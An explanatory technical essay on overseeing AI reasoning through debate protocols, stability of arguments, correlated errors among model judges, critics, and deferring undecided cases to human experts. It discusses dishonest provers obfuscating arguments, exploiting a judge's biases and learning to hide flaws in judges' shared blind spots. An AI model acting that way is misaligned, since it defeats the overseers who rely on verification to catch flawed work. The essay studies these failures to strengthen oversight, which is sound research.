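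This works because the argument is stable, which means small errors about the subclaims cannot cause a large error about the main claim. Suppose the estimator's overall probability for each subclaim is wrong by at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability it implies for the main claim is then wrong by at most ρ times ε. The table gives ρ for five true subclaims under three different rules, with an error of 5 percentage points on each subclaim.

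| The main claim is true if | ρ | Largest error about the main claim | ρ¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five subclaims are true | 5 | 25 points | 9.8 million |
| At least four are true | 2.5 | 12.5 points | 9,500 |
| At least three are true | 1.67 | 8.3 points | 165 |

The last column shows how much training is needed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that with *d* rounds, training takes roughly ρ*ᵈ* debates before the rewards provide much information about honesty. In the older protocol, with five subclaims per round, an opponent that picked subclaims at random would catch a single flaw about once in 5*ᵈ* debates. The new protocol therefore has no advantage for an argument that needs all its subclaims, but a large one for an argument that needs only a majority of them.

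Without stability, a dishonest estimator can spread its doubt across so many subclaims that the honest prover gains little by challenging any one of them. Suppose the ten subclaims in the earlier example were all true. The estimator could still call the main claim almost certainly false and give each subclaim 90%, as it did when one of them was false. The honest prover can then gain only 10 points by picking a subclaim, although the estimator was completely wrong about the main claim. If that subclaim splits into ten more, the estimator can spread the remaining doubt across them and reduce the gain to one point.

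### What the theorem guarantees

The completeness result assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and split the problem in a stable way. An honest prover then earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*⁺¹, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power.

The soundness result covers every prover, including one that splits the problem into subclaims nobody can answer. For each prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that keeps the prover's average reward below

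*s*/ρ*ᵈ*⁺¹ + η,

where *s* is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is a small error that a larger estimator can reduce. A prover that is right on 80% of questions thus earns at most about 80% of what an honest prover with stable arguments could earn, so it does better to be right more often.

Only the completeness result depends on stability. If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may lose its reward, but a dishonest prover still can't gain by obfuscating. This is why the researchers say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, whether they are true or false. But the prover needs only one stable argument for its answer, and training gives it a reason to look for one.

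Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that dishonesty brings no advantage on average. This is weaker than soundness in the strict sense, because it doesn't guarantee that the judge can tell who is right in each debate. The protocol is therefore better suited to training a prover than to deciding whether to accept a particular solution.

The order of moves also differs from that in the prover-verifier games of Anil and colleagues, where the verifier should commit first. Here the prover commits first, because its honest strategy works against any estimator, while the estimator has to adapt to a particular prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update.

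### The mistake in the first version

The main theorem in the 2025 version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as authors, found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 revision. The original definition limited changes in each subclaim's conditional probability, which is its chance of being true given the answers to earlier subclaims. The corrected definition limits changes in each subclaim's marginal probability, which is its overall chance of being true.

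In the five-trial example, if the estimator may lower each conditional probability by at most 5 points, the chance that three or more trials fail is only about 0.1%. But the estimator could instead assign a 95% probability to all five trials being sound and a 5% probability to all five failing together. Each trial's overall probability would still be wrong by only 5 points, yet the main claim would fail 5% of the time.

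Some of the estimator's conditional probabilities are now badly wrong, because it gives the other trials no chance of success once the first has failed. But the prover can challenge them only if the debate reaches that situation, which happens 5% of the time. The original definition does not seem to have accounted for errors that the estimator hides in such unlikely cases, so it made arguments look far more stable than they were.

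The original theorem also required the error about the main claim to be smaller than the largest error about a subclaim, which means a ρ below 1. The corrected version allows larger values of ρ but requires more debates for them. The new measure equals fractional block sensitivity, which theorists already use to describe how easily changes to a function's inputs alter its output.

### Barnes's objection and the replies

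When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but said it should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes had always seen the problem as one of completeness. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it then also ignores honest arguments that look the same. The new protocol recovers only the honest arguments that are stable. Barnes did not think it solved the examples in the 2020 post, and called the paper's title somewhat misleading. The July 2026 revision still has that title, although its abstract refers to mitigating the problem.

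Irving agreed with Barnes, and said that later experiments on debate had been too weak to detect obfuscation. The announcement had already acknowledged that the 2020 post discussed the need for stability, and that the paper left open whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, a collaborator of Irving's, was more positive, suggesting that Barnes might have known all along that only completeness was at stake, but that most people familiar with the problem had not, so the result should change their views considerably.

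Barnes is right about the original problem, since the protocol cannot separate a true argument from a false one when both depend on every step. But ignoring every suspicious argument would also mean ignoring long arguments with plenty of independent support, even if the prover could answer every question about them. The protocol lets an honest prover earn a reward for these arguments, and an honest opponent no longer needs vastly more computing power than a dishonest prover. This is better than default rejection, though how much better depends on how many important questions have stable arguments.

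Barnes thought the honest debaters in 2020 might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that a stable argument exists whenever the basic claims have enough independent evidence, because a majority vote can then outweigh individual errors. But if all five caffeine trials used the same faulty exam, their evidence would not be independent. They would fail together, and the judge might not notice the connection. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a follow-up that presents another protocol, also describes the earlier result as limited to problems with sufficiently stable decompositions.

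Some knowledge may have no stable argument that a person can follow. Barnes mentions a model that learns to translate without seeing any translated examples. Its reasons for choosing a word may lie in patterns across millions of sentences, none of which proves much. Irving adds that the prover must also know the answers to its own subclaims, because almost any problem can be rewritten in a redundant mathematical form that has plenty of independent evidence but whose subclaims the prover could not answer.

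Mathematical proofs fit the protocol badly because one wrong step usually invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol could require a Lean proof for every mathematical subclaim and leave less precise claims to debate. For code, they imagine the prover supplying many tests, so that the case for a program does not depend on any one of them. Tests are much better evidence that a program usually works than that it has no bugs.

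### From the theorem to real models

The theorem assumes that the estimator is roughly as capable as the prover. When a reader asked what happens if only the prover knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator should be able to see the prover's reasoning or its context. The guarantee fails if the prover is much stronger, so a weak judge can't serve as the estimator for a strong prover. The judge can only decide the simple claims at the end, and an operator has to train a second strong model to oppose the prover.

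Even those final decisions can cause trouble if the judge is biased. Another reader described a judge that always finds positive-sounding claims more probable. The prover could then choose subclaims that exploit this bias, and the estimator would lose whether it contradicted the judge or gave inconsistent probabilities. Irving called systematic human error a big issue that needs more work. The same worry applies to AI judges with predictable biases.

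The soundness proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting the estimator's probabilities wherever the prover can distinguish them from the true answers. Each correction requires knowing those answers, so nobody could run this procedure on problems whose answers are unknown. The proof uses the procedure to show that the finished estimator would be reasonably small, but the limit on its size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims.

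In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first complete attempt to train language models this way. Their prover and estimator both started from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and debated multiple-choice questions about long passages. Stronger models judged the final claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear improvement, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also failed to learn reliably. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave all of them a probability near 50%.

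Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that scale alone does not explain it. The experiment cannot settle whether they are right, because the models were small, the debates were short and the judges' answers were noisy. It also did not test obfuscation, because the prover never learned to construct a coherent argument. Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the theory. They recommend training an estimator on cleaner subclaims until its probabilities are reliable, and only then testing it on arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

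## Checking further before deciding

Before applying a default, an operator can use more computing time on an undecided case. The judge can read the solution again, other judges can read it, or a critic can look for flaws. Looking up missing facts also helps, as it did for judges of factual answers. An extra check is useful only if it can catch flaws that earlier checks missed, and copies of one model tend to miss the same flaws. A stronger critic can do better if the judge tests the critic's objections. Some cases stay undecided after every practical check, so the operator still needs a default.

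### The value of a clean check

Suppose a judge receives 160 correct and 160 flawed solutions. Each check finds the flaw in a flawed solution half the time and never objects to a correct one. If the checks are independent, 10 flawed solutions pass four checks, along with all 160 correct ones. A solution that has passed all four then has a 10 in 170 chance of being flawed, or about 6%.

Now suppose that 80 of the flawed solutions contain errors that every copy of the judge misses. Four checks catch all but 5 of the other 80, so 85 flawed solutions pass along with the 160 correct ones. A solution that passes has about a 35% chance of being flawed, and even unlimited checks could reduce that only to 33%.

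An operator who sees four clean checks cannot tell which of the two situations produced them. To find out, the operator needs to take solutions with known flaws and run the judge on each one many times. If the checks were independent, ten checks would all miss the flaw in about one flawed solution in a thousand. If the judge instead misses a third of the flaws in all ten checks, it has a blind spot that more runs will not remove.

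Real judges also object to correct solutions. If each check has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct solution, four checks will produce at least one false objection for about 19% of correct solutions.

### How much judges' errors overlap

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the same model several times which of two responses was better and measured how strongly its errors were correlated. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means the model errs on the same cases every time. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Predictions of majority-vote accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, and by 0.8 points when they allowed for the correlation.

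A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ, this number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth about 1.04 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than 1.05.

Using different models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Answers were scored against the majority opinion of 100 people,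 so some of these items may be ambiguous.

The strongest models' errors overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs in a preference benchmark, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between the errors of a frontier model and those of a small open model was only 0.07.

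| Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs of one Qwen3 model (Yang and colleagues) | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |
| Five runs of one MiniMax model (Yang and colleagues) | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Three frontier models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Six frontier and five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

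The majority vote of the mixed group in the last row was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models, because the small models are often wrong and each had an equal vote. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. None of these tasks involved checking proofs, where the overlap could be larger or smaller, so an operator has to measure it on the solutions at hand.

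### Rejecting on a single objection

As with the comments on students' programs, a majority vote can overrule the few checks that find a flaw. If each of five independent checks has a 30% chance of finding it, at least one will find it 83% of the time, but a majority will do so only 16% of the time.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof as soon as any check reports an error. In their tests on Olympiad-level proofs, majority voting barely improved on a single check, while rejecting a proof on any reported error kept improving results as they added checks. In their best version, the model first reads the whole proof, then examines each half closely, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. These three levels take at most seven checks.

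On 1,000 proofs graded by people, this procedure raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%. Some of that fall seems to come from errors in the grades. When Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that were graded correct but that GPT-5-mini had rejected, they found serious errors in 10 and minor ones in 6. The other 4 objections were baseless. For the smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 were baseless. The rule therefore rejects far fewer correct proofs when the judge's objections are usually right.

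*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a 2026 paper that uses the same all-must-accept rule, points out that another run can add an objection but never remove one. So with more runs, false acceptances can only fall and false rejections can only rise.

### Checking the objections

Baseless objections matter less if something checks them too. Checking an objection is usually easier than finding one, because the checker knows where to look. Shao and colleagues built their procedure for labeling proofs on this difference. It works as follows:

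1. The verifier analyzes the proof *n* times, independently. Each analysis lists any issues and gives a score of 1, 0.5 or 0.
2. For every analysis that scores the proof below 1, a model makes *m* assessments of whether the issues are real and justify the score. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the assessments confirm it.
3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score.
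4. If no analysis contains a legitimate issue, the proof receives a score of 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to human experts.

For example, suppose that *n* is 8 and *k* is 2.

| Scores from the eight analyses | Result of checking the objections | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Eight give 1 | Nothing to check | 1 |
| Seven give 1, one gives 0 | The objection is not confirmed | 1 |
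| Five give 1, three give 0 | Two objections are confirmed | 0 |
| Seven give 1, one gives 0 | The objection is confirmed | None: discard or send to an expert |

This procedure combines default acceptance with abstention and escalation. It accepts a proof if no objection survives checking, even though nothing has shown the proof to be correct. It gives a low score only if objections are repeated and confirmed. In cases between these two, it leaves the proof unlabeled or asks an expert. Shao and colleagues' search for contest proofs was stricter, because it continued if even one of the 64 checks raised an objection, including a baseless one.

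In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure completely replaced human labeling, and in quality checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. Training the verifier to score well with the model that checks objections also raised the average quality score of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, although that same model assigned the scores. The accuracy of the verifier's proof scores stayed the same.

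The label of 1 is the weak point because all *n* analyses come from the same verifier. If that verifier consistently misses a kind of flaw, no analysis raises an objection to check. The flawed proof then enters the training data labeled as perfect, which trains the next verifier to accept similar proofs.

### Adding a critic

A different model may catch flaws that repeated checks by the judge would miss. Elasky and colleagues tested this with five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model acted as prover and wrote an answer, and a second copy of it acted as critic, free to agree or disagree. The prover and critic argued for two rounds, and then the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also gave verdicts after one-sided advocacy, in which only the prover argued.

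The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of colored grids before and after a transformation and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. The judge always saw the whole problem and the answer, so the critic could help only by pointing out something the judge had overlooked.

The table compares debate with one-sided advocacy. Its last two columns give the figure for advocacy first and the figure for debate second.

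| Task | Prover and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 | False acceptances, as a share of all cases | Correct verdicts for which the judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 16.0%, 8.7% | 99%, 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 18.3%, 8.3% | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 27.7%, 18.5% | 100%, 100% |
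| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 13.5%, 13.5% | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 13.3%, 14.9% | 67%, 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three pairs. In the other two, the differences could be due to chance, though the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points. Where debate helped, it mainly prevented false acceptances. About 26% of the programs by Qwen3.5-122B were wrong, and the judge accepted roughly 60% of these after advocacy and 33% after debate. False rejections hardly changed.

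Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to test the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Checking being easier than solving is not enough, since all five provers were better at checking answers than at producing them, yet the criticism from two of them was useless to the judge.

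Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether missing just one would remove the benefit. The experiment also covered only five pairs. The figures for the judge's own checking come from a Claude Opus model that read a sample of transcripts, without human spot checks.

The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit. In the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict as in the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases when it saw only the answer and that message. For the larger Qwen pair, this shorter version cost about 2 cents per program, versus 6 cents for the full debate. When two independent provers each defended their own answer, the larger Qwen judge's score did not change significantly, and the smaller one's fell.

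A critic also helps less when the judge is stronger. The gain of 14.0 points for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 under the simpler prompt discussed earlier, and to 3.3 when Qwen3.5-122B itself was the judge. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The stronger judge scored 0.80 from the answer alone, compared with 0.66 for the weaker one, but both scored about 0.85 after seeing the critic's first message.

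### One flaw caught and one ignored

One of the programming problems asks for a tree with *n* points in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number *s*. A point's subtree is that point and everything below it. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when all the points except the root hang directly from it, so that the root's subtree has size *n* and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees has size 1.

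The prover's program answered "No" only when *s* was below *n* or above the largest possible sum. It therefore tried to build trees that cannot exist, and it failed six of ten hidden tests. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, found no mistake and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct lower bound, the judge worked out the bound for itself and then tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which was not among the examples. The smallest possible sum for three points is 5, so the program should have answered "No", and the judge rejected it.

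In the other case, the prover and critic were copies of gpt-oss-120B. Given an input of 0, the program should have printed 1, but it printed 4. The critic identified this input and the correct answer, but wrongly claimed that the program would print 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of test cases in which the program handled 0 separately and printed 1, though the program contained no such special case. The judge dismissed the objection and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

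The program was only a few lines long, and running it once would have settled the dispute. An operator can arrange such a run for any objection that names a failing input. Running the program would also protect correct programs from mistaken critics. One critic traced a correct program but left out a line that lowers a counter, concluded the output was wrong, and repeated the same trace after the prover pointed out the missing line.

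Such errors limit how much a judge can rely on a critic's opinion alone. In the five pairs, 3% to 33% of the critic's objections were to correct answers. Of the answers the critic agreed with, 9% to 26% were wrong. The critic usually accepted these wrong answers because it had adopted the prover's way of looking at the problem. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding critics for objections that the judge can test, such as one that gives a specific failing input, and asking the judge to compare the two sides' approaches before it decides.

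### An earlier study with the opposite result

In February 2026, three months before this study, two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, published mostly negative results. They compared debate with one-sided advocacy in 16 conditions, using programming problems and an earlier kind of ARC puzzle. The judge was less accurate with debate in 11 conditions, about equally accurate in 4 and more accurate in 1. Showing the judge only the answers, without arguments, usually worked at least as well as either format.

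The worst results came from programming debates in which two copies of GPT-5-mini each defended its own program and GPT-5-nano judged. The judge accepted 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, compared with 39% after advocacy and 30% when given only the programs. When both programs were wrong, its verdicts were right 11% of the time with debate and 62% with advocacy. Elasky and Nakasako thought the judge saw two confident sides answering each other's objections and concluded that one had to be right.

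The later paper attributes this to the tests instead. A review of the original benchmark's 1,140 problems found a fault in the tests or the description of 57%. For example, one problem asked for a series covering a date range, including the first and last days. For January 1 to 10, that means ten entries, but the test required nine. Both provers wrote programs that produced ten. The judge correctly accepted them, but this was counted as a false acceptance because the programs failed the test.

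Faulty tests can't fully explain why debate did worse. The earlier study had already used a partly corrected version of the benchmark, and the judge that saw only the programs faced the same tests. Debate also did worse than advocacy on some puzzles, where a grid either matches the solution or does not. With one prover from GPT-5-mini and no selection among speeches, the judge was right on 72.6% of puzzles after debate and 78.0% after advocacy.

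The models and the format probably matter too. The judges in the first study were GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-4B also gained nothing from debate in the second. The second study did not use the format with two rival answers, which had produced the 90% figure. Nobody has separated the effects of the tests, the models and the format by changing them one at a time. Still, both studies suggest that adding arguments is risky when the judge cannot check them.

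### What other experiments add

Results from other groups depend on the task and the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat one-sided advocacy on every task when the advocate had to defend a randomly assigned answer. Debate also worked better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

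In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned sides on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy after one-sided advocacy was about 50%. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72% to 48% for the small model Gemma-3-4B. It also fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop could be due to chance.

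The same experiments suggest that judges should vote before they talk to each other. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Accuracy started low because the researchers had given about half of the copies false beliefs. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, giving up correct answers as well as wrong ones, while judges in the majority changed theirs 5% of the time. A lone judge who has found a real flaw may therefore drop the objection because two others missed it. Under the single-objection rule, the objection would be checked separately before it could be dropped.

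### When doubt remains

An operator should fix the number of extra checks in advance and count every result, including the objections. If the operator instead repeats a check until one finds no flaw, a judge that misses a flaw half the time will pass 97% of flawed solutions within five attempts.

If the judge still can neither confirm nor dismiss an objection, it should not accept the solution. It can ask the prover to supply the disputed step or run the program on the disputed input. If that does not settle the objection, the judge should include the objection when it passes on the case, so that the next reviewer knows where to look.

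If no check finds a flaw but the judge still cannot confirm the solution, the decision depends on how many flawed solutions pass such checks. In the running example, the judge is undecided on 200 correct and 100 flawed solutions. Suppose 50 of the flaws are in a blind spot that all its copies share. Even if further checks catch the other 50 without raising any false objections, each remaining solution has only an 80% chance of being correct. If a false acceptance does nine times the damage of a false rejection, the judge needs a 90% chance to accept, so it should reject the remaining solutions or abstain. More checks of the same kind would miss the same 50 flaws. The judge could accept the remaining solutions only if no more than 22 of the 100 flaws were in the blind spot.

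If both errors do equal damage, accepting by default is already the better policy here, but checks that take little effort are still worthwhile because they halve the number of false acceptances.

An operator can estimate these numbers by running the whole procedure on a small sample with known answers. The sample should consist of undecided cases, because a critic that does well on all solutions may do much worse on the ones the judge could not decide. It should also come from the current prover, because training can favor flaws in the blind spot. In the example where the prover had learned to hide its flaws, 400 of the 600 undecided solutions were flawed. If all those flaws are in the blind spot, the chance that an undecided solution is correct stays at one in three, however many checks find nothing wrong. The judge should then reject these solutions, even if both errors do equal damage,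 unless it can pass them to a reviewer who is likely to see what its copies miss.

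## Passing the case to an expert

Passing an undecided case to a reviewer, whether a person or a stronger model, helps only if the reviewer is likely to do better than the judge. The judge cannot assume this just because it is unsure, since the reviewer may be even less reliable on that case. People catch many errors that models miss, but researchers have not found a dependable way to predict which ones. Reviewers also have limited time, which a prover can use up by submitting many solutions that the judge cannot assess.

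### When the expert would do better

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same loss, *c*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace *c* with the loss from whatever the expert then decides. Let *h*(*x*) be the judge's verdict on a solution *x*, *m* the expert's verdict and *y* the right one. Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the judge passes the case on and 0 if it decides. The goal is to minimize the average of

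(1 − *r*(*x*)) · ℓ(*x*, *y*, *h*(*x*)) + *r*(*x*) · ℓₑ(*x*, *y*, *m*),

where ℓ is the loss from the judge's verdict and ℓₑ is the loss from the expert's, including any fee. If ℓₑ always equals *c*, this is Chow's problem again. If every wrong verdict has a loss of 1 and the expert is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the judge. If the expert charges a fee, the expert's chance of being right must exceed the judge's by at least that fee.

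Suppose the judge is 60% sure that a long proof is flawed, and the only available expert works in another field and is right about such proofs 55% of the time. A judge that abstains below 80% would pass the proof on, although its own verdict is more likely to be right. In another case, the judge is 90% sure that a program is correct, but an engineer who knows how the company uses it would be right 99% of the time. With the same threshold, the judge would decide the case itself, although passing it on would cut the chance of an error from 10% to 1%, which justifies a fee of up to 0.09 if an error counts as a loss of 1.

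The judge can learn this rule from past cases that include both the right answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" as a third output beside "correct" and "flawed". On each example, training raises the output for the right answer, and also raises "defer" if the expert was right. Ideally, each answer's output ends up proportional to the chance that the answer is right, and "defer" to the chance that the expert is right. For the long proof, those chances are 60% for "flawed", 40% for "correct" and 55% for the expert, which give outputs of 39%, 26% and 35% when scaled to add up to 100%. The judge follows the largest output, so it answers "flawed" itself instead of deferring. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimizing their training loss leads to the optimal rule if the model is flexible enough.

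A simpler method trains the judge alone, estimates separately how often the expert is right, and compares the two. A judge trained this way doesn't learn to concentrate on the cases the expert handles badly. In Mozannar and Sontag's example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple classifier trained on everything fits neither group well, but one trained together with the deferral rule can specialize in the smaller group. An operator who cannot retrain the judge has to use what *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) calls a two-stage method, which freezes the judge and trains only the deferral rule.

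Either way, someone has to collect the expert's verdicts on cases with known answers, which takes a lot of work for research-level proofs. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that training can succeed with substantially fewer expert queries. Most methods learn their deferral rule in advance for one model and one expert, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). The rule may therefore be wrong for a different expert.

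### From cheaper judges to stronger ones

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a chain of AI judges that predict which of two responses people would prefer. It works as follows:

1. The cheapest judge sees a few example preferences from one human annotator and gives the probability that each response is better. It repeats this with examples from other annotators, up to five in all.
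2. The system averages these probabilities. The response with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the judge's confidence.
3. If the confidence reaches the judge's threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise, a stronger judge repeats the process with its own threshold.
4. If the strongest judge is not confident enough either, the system abstains.

Averaging made the judges less overconfident. For GPT-4-turbo on one set of chatbot answers, the average gap between its confidence and how often it agreed with people fell from 22 to 10 percentage points. Most of this improvement seems to come from varying the examples, since the gap was 11 points even when the researchers assigned the example preferences at random.

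To set a threshold, the researchers start with the strictest value and lower it until the upper bound on disagreement would exceed the target. Because the order is fixed, they do not need to correct for trying many thresholds. With 90% confidence, the verdicts then agree with the human majority at least as often as the operator requires. In 1,000 random trials on each of two tasks, about 91% met the target.

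| Task | Target agreement with people | Coverage | Share of verdicts from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 56% | 44% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63% | 18% |
| Chatbot answers | 80% | 79% | 12% |

GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot answers. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its stated probability was at least 85% would have covered 95% of them but almost never met the 85% target. The savings depend on the number of simulated annotators. With one, the chain cost about two-thirds as much as a single GPT-4 call per case. With five, it cost almost three times as much, for only two more points of coverage.

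Each judge in this chain hands a case to the next when its own confidence is low, without estimating whether the next judge will do better. The cases left at the end are harder for people too. On average, 82% of annotators sided with the majority on the cases where the system abstained, compared with 90% on the others, so one person's opinion would settle them less reliably. The guarantee covers agreement with people, who can be wrong. It held when Jung and colleagues calibrated the judges on answers from some models and tested them on answers from others, but none of those models had learned to exploit the judges.

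### Dividing the work between people and models

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) divided fact-checking between people and an AI rater. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. The AI rater searched the web and rated each sentence up to 50 times. Its final rating was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of its ratings that agreed with that one. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's rating for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

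The gain was larger when people saw what the AI rater had found but not what it had concluded. When they saw its search results and selected quotations, the human majority was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. The benefit of showing evidence disappeared in a later round, after the human raters had become better at the task. By then, showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

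A follow-up on more varied tasks was less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 human judgments on 3,957 questions about topics such as deception, bias and unsafe actions by AI agents. The most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. A perfect router, which picked the right source whenever either was right, would have reached 78.0%. The routers they tested averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources, even though the researchers counted only the best routing rule for each of 260 setups.

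These routers relied on confidence, which was a weak guide. A right answer from Claude Sonnet had higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 73% of the time (chance would be 50%). On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were less accurate when they chose among its three leading answers (20.6%) than when they had no help (36.7%). The comparison was not a controlled experiment, but it fits the results from Google DeepMind. Human errors were also less correlated with each model's errors (0.41) than the two models' errors were with each other (0.60). People are therefore a promising second opinion, provided the judge's suggestions do not lead them to make the same mistakes.

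When the judge can't decide whether a solution is flawed, it may help to let the expert form an opinion before seeing the judge's. The judge can then share its specific objections, since the expert can test them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a deferral rule that chooses both the expert and the information that expert receives. For each expert, the rule finds the information source with the lowest expected loss, including the source's fee, and then compares the experts. An expert who would do worse than others unaided can become the best choice if the right document corrects that expert's usual mistakes.

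### Filtering out flawed solutions before review

On hard research problems, most attempts are flawed, so an expert can spend nearly all the available time reading bad solutions. As before, let *s* be the share of attempts that are correct, and let *t* and *f* be the shares of correct and flawed solutions that the judge lets through, in this case to an expert. For each correct solution that reaches the expert, the expert reads on average

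1 + (1 − *s*)*f* / (*st*)

solutions. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, set a limit on how many correct solutions the judge may lose, such as 5%, and then make *f* as small as possible. The limit protects rare discoveries, which an operator could otherwise lose by rejecting almost everything.

Their method, OSVerify, separates proposing errors from checking them:

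1. One model looks for errors in the whole solution. It then splits the solution in two, splits each part again if there is enough to split, and searches every part with the full solution still in view. For each error, it names a step and explains why the error could invalidate the solution.
2. A second model, the validator, receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It labels the error as unreal, minor or substantial, and repeats this 16 times.
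3. The solution's score is the largest number of "substantial" votes for any one error.
4. If the score reaches a threshold, the system rejects the solution. Otherwise, the solution goes to an expert.

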